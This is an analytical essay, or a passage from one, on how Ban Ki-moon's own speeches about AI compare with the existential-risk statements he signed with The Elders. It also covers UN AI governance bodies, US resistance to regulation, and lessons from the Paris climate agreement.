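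The group did not adopt the slowdown. On 21 September 2026 The Elders published principles for leaders, writing that the goal of cooperation "is not to slow progress" but to make AI safe and beneficial. That is hard to reconcile with what their chair had signed two months before, unless he sees a slowdown as a last resort. In other respects the principles are tougher than the March call. The first sentence again uses the word "existential", and The Elders write that AI "must never control humans" and tell the United States and China to begin negotiations on common safety standards. Naming the two countries may be the most useful change since 2023, because the original plan left it to any willing country to go first and none did.

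### What governments have set up so far

The UN now has two bodies devoted to AI governance, both of which the General Assembly created in 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose appointment Guterres announced in New Delhi in February 2026 in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. Johnson reported that in June the panel warned of catastrophe from AI acting by itself as well as from people misusing it, a wider range of dangers than The Elders usually cite. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Neither body can inspect a data centre or stop a company from doing anything, but every country gets the same evidence from the panel and a seat at the dialogue, which is most of what The Elders asked for in October 2024.

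In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a light structure, partly because large new institutions are hard to build. It added that the calculation may change "if or when risks become more acute", and that AI might then need monitoring, verification and enforcement. It did not say how to tell when risks had reached that point.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, and to tell one another about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to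 set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His requests are closer to the 2023 proposal than anything governments have agreed to, though he did not ask for an agency. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to see them through.

He has some support among governments. In September, leaders of 22 countries and institutions, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and the European Commission, called for common rules among UN members, according to El Pregonero's *Líderes de veintidós países e instituciones piden que la IA sea supervisada* (2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks, as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

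The United States is the main obstacle to what The Elders have asked for. In September President Donald Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that relies mostly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The Elders had ruled out this approach in Seoul. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

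A majority in the General Assembly could still ask the International Law Commission for a draft treaty over American objections. But the treaty would not bind countries that did not join, and most of the leading AI companies are American. The IAEA had a much easier start because US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in a speech to the UN in 1953.

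## What has Ban himself said about AI?

Ban signed both Elders statements that call AI an existential threat, in May 2023 and October 2024, and the open letter with FLI. In his own speeches and interviews, he has usually described AI as a powerful technology with social costs that governments and companies should manage. He does not appear to have called it an existential threat in his own words, or to have asked for an international AI agency except by signing the Seoul statement.

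The signatures are still some evidence of Ban's views, because he could have declined to sign. But a joint text has to suit everyone who signs it, so his own speeches are a better guide to what he most wants people to hear. Journalists usually reported only a few sentences of each speech, so a report that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that he didn't mention it either.

### Before the open letter

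Ban's most pointed words about AI may be those on weapons from his time as Secretary-General. In a November 2013 report to the Security Council on protecting civilians in war, he asked whether it is moral to leave decisions about lethal force to machines, and who would be legally responsible if a machine committed a war crime. He wanted governments to discuss these questions immediately, before such weapons spread. UN staff draft reports of this kind, so the words are an official position as much as a personal one.

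In September 2018, a year after joining The Elders, Ban gave a speech in Seoul on human evolution and the AI revolution, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Former Secretary General Ban Ki-moon spoke about human evolution and AI revolution*. He spoke at the Munhwa Future Report, a conference meant to clear up misunderstandings about AI. Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell also took part, more than five years before Ban and Tegmark signed the same open letter. The institute didn't quote Ban's speech, so the event is evidence of little more than his early interest in AI.

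According to the subheading of Kwon's May 2023 *Korea Times* interview, both Robinson and Ban called for "collective action towards AI regulation", but Kwon quoted only Robinson on AI.

On 1 June, the day after The Elders published their AI statement, Ban gave a keynote speech at the Jeju Forum, a yearly peace conference on a South Korean island. He urged the United States and China to work together despite their rivalry, and suggested that South Korea could mediate. The news agency UPI reported that he named climate change, terrorism and cybersecurity as subjects for cooperation, but did not report any mention of AI.

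That October, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, gave a lecture on AI at Korea University, and Ban gave one on climate later the same day. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ban Ki-moon and Eric Horvitz... Korea University Special Lecture on Climate Change*, Ban called climate the most important thing in the world and said that without continued effort, a mass extinction would kill 70% of humans and animals within a hundred years. Climate scientists do not generally predict anything close to this.

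### From the open letter to Shanghai

In March 2024 Ban used The Elders' newsletter to ask readers to sign the open letter. He wrote of "the existential threats we face" without mentioning AI. This is poor evidence that he was avoiding the subject, since he did not mention climate change either. He was reporting on the Munich Security Conference, where the group's delegation had talked about nuclear arms control, the pandemic treaty and above all the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

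He did mention AI later that month, in *Ban Ki-moon: Building consensus only way to better future* (2024), a written interview with China's state news agency, Xinhua. Although he had signed the open letter six weeks earlier, he listed AI as one of several promising technologies, along with big data, quantum computing, new materials, renewable energy and the life sciences. He expected these technologies to change the future fundamentally, and said that countries could deal with the challenges they bring only by cooperating.

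During 2025 Ban spoke often about global governance and seldom about AI. At the Boao Forum in March he addressed a session on what should follow the UN Summit of the Future, where governments had adopted the Global Digital Compact. *Boao Forum highlights role of multilateralism* (Cao, 2025) quotes his warning of "a growing global governance deficit" but nothing from him about AI. The forum had a separate panel on AI governance. Xinhua's *Boao forum sends reassuring message to unstable, uncertain world* (2025) attributes a warning about unmanaged AI risks to Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and reports Ban's remarks on free trade and globalisation. In October, according to Xinhua's *Former UN chief urges APEC to champion multilateralism, regional cooperation*, he asked the Asia-Pacific economies to cooperate on digital standards and praised China's leadership in digital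 governance, but did not name AI.

He said more on 11 November 2025, at a business forum in Manila. Hidalgo (2025) reported in *Ban Ki-moon: Humanity must act together to secure the future* that he called AI a "powerful force" transforming every aspect of business. He thought it could help with the UN's development goals, and he named bias, loss of privacy, job losses and weak digital governance as problems. He said the companies that succeed will be those that use AI responsibly. He also said "AI is not replacing us," which is more reassuring than anything he had signed. In the same speech he described climate change as an existential threat.

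Ban's fullest remarks on AI governance come from his speech at the Shanghai Forum, which opened on 24 April 2026, according to Fudan University's *Shanghai Forum 2026 Calls for Shared Responsibility and AI-Driven Solutions* (2026). The organisers published the full transcript, so readers can see what he left out. Ban described a race between technological progress and institutions' ability to keep up. He said that AI and biotechnology hold "immense promise" but also bring deep uncertainty. He expected AI without proper governance to deepen inequality, widen the digital divide and fragment the world further. He asked for rules that ensure transparency, accountability and fair access.

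Ban did not talk about extinction, engineered pathogens, accidental nuclear war or loss of control, and he proposed no treaty or agency for AI. Another speaker that day came closer to discussing the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. Xue Zizhao, a vice president of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, described a future in which AI models help design their own successors, and said his company was building towards it.

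### How Ban tells the story of the Paris agreement

In Shanghai, Ban spoke for far longer about the Paris climate agreement than about AI. Governments adopted the agreement in December 2015, but it could take effect only after at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had formally joined.

On 3 September 2016, just before a G20 summit in Hangzhou, President Xi Jinping invited Ban and President Barack Obama to the city. Ban recalled his surprise when each president handed him his country's ratification. He put China's share of emissions at 22% and the American share at 14%, which makes 36%. He then hurried to the European Union, which he said added 13% and took the total "easily" past the threshold.

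It did not, since his three figures add up to 49%. The official shares used for the treaty were about 20% for China, 18% for the United States and 12% for the EU, a total of 50%. Even that overstates Europe's part, because only the emissions of the seven EU members that had ratified counted when the agreement passed the threshold on 5 October. India, with about 4%, and dozens of smaller emitters made up the difference. Ban had also helped bring in more countries by hosting an event in New York on 21 September at which 31 joined.

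Some of the dates in the transcript are also wrong. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, not in December, and the American withdrawal on inauguration day was in 2025, not 2017. The organisers note that Ban did not review the text, so some of the errors may not be his.

The main point of the story holds up. China and the United States were the two largest emitters, and by joining together they removed the usual excuse for waiting, that the other had not acted. Ban seems to think global agreements come about when leaders of the most powerful countries act first and the others follow. The plan in the Seoul statement is quite different, because any country could have started it.

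He may also have become less attached to treaties. China Daily's *Senior political figures highlight forum's critical role* (2025) paraphrased him as suggesting, at a forum in China in late 2025, that global governance should "transcend rigid treaties" and rely on adaptable networks of cooperation based on trust. One paraphrased sentence about governance in general is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA.

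### What the Paris case suggests for AI

Ban did not apply the Paris story to AI, so the comparison here is analysis and not his view.

The first difficulty is that AI is much more concentrated than emissions. Suppose an AI treaty took effect once its members held 55% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. By that estimate, no group of countries could reach the threshold without the United States. The Paris agreement could have taken effect without American membership, though more slowly. Counting members instead of computing power would avoid giving one country a veto, but the treaty might then take effect without covering most of the industry.

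Ban himself named the other weakness in Shanghai, where he said the agreement is in trouble because the United States left, and urged China to carry on regardless. *Ban Ki-moon calls for stronger China-ROK climate cooperation* (Hou, 2026) reports that a month earlier, at Boao, he had said he was sure the Americans would return after Donald Trump's term but that climate change would not wait for them.

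The Paris Agreement was easy to leave partly because of the terms that helped bring the United States in. Countries set their own emissions targets and face no penalty for missing them, which helped Obama join without a Senate vote and let his successor leave without one. The rush to bring the agreement into force in 2016 did slow the first withdrawal, because no country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect for it, and leaving took another year. Trump announced that withdrawal in June 2017, but the United States remained a member until November 2020. The second withdrawal took only a year because the three-year wait had long passed. Negotiators of an AI agreement could require a long notice period for every withdrawal.

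A departure would probably do more damage to an AI agreement than to a climate one. When one country stops cutting emissions, other countries' cuts still help, and no other country left the Paris agreement after the first American withdrawal. If a leading AI power abandoned shared safety limits, its rivals would fear falling behind and might drop the limits too. Waiting up to four years for the next president would also do more harm because AI changes so fast; ChatGPT came out only about four years ago.

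### Why he signed more than he said

This is probably partly because The Elders divided up the work. When they published the Seoul statement, Robinson, as chair, made the comparison with the start of the nuclear age in 1945. AI was not among the subjects for which The Elders praised Ban in 2025. But a division of work can't explain his remarks in Manila or Shanghai, where he was not speaking for the group.

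Ban's focus on climate better explains why he said so little about AI. He returned to climate at almost every event, including some on other subjects, and in half an hour he couldn't cover everything. This doesn't explain why he was so mild when he did talk about AI.

He also adapts to his audience, as his accounts of the Paris agreement show. At Jeju he said the agreement would have been impossible without Obama and Xi. In Shanghai he gave Xi most of the credit and asked the audience to applaud him. In a May 2025 lecture to Korean students at a memorial hall in his birthplace, he said he had brought about the agreement himself through many difficulties, according to the Ban Ki-moon Foundation's *제7기 기후환경리더 양성과정 특강* (2025). A business audience in Manila might well prefer to hear about responsible companies than about catastrophe. Audience preference is a weaker explanation for Shanghai, where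 a warning about severe dangers would hardly have been out of place, since seven of the forum's sixteen side sessions had AI in their titles and one of those was on managing its risks.

Ban may also think AI is less dangerous than the texts he signed suggest. He could still have signed them in good faith, because The Elders use "existential" broadly. He doesn't usually speak cautiously; in 2023 he told students that climate change could kill most of humanity. If he feared anything similar from AI, he would probably have said so by now. Climate seems to be the main reason for the gap, and a milder view of AI is a likely second, though a few full transcripts could easily change that judgement.

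Ban did not sign The Elders' March 2026 call on AI, but he had stepped down nine months earlier, so the lack of his signature does not show whether he agreed with it. On 27 March, the day the group published the call, he was at Boao, speaking at a round table on climate cooperation between China and South Korea.
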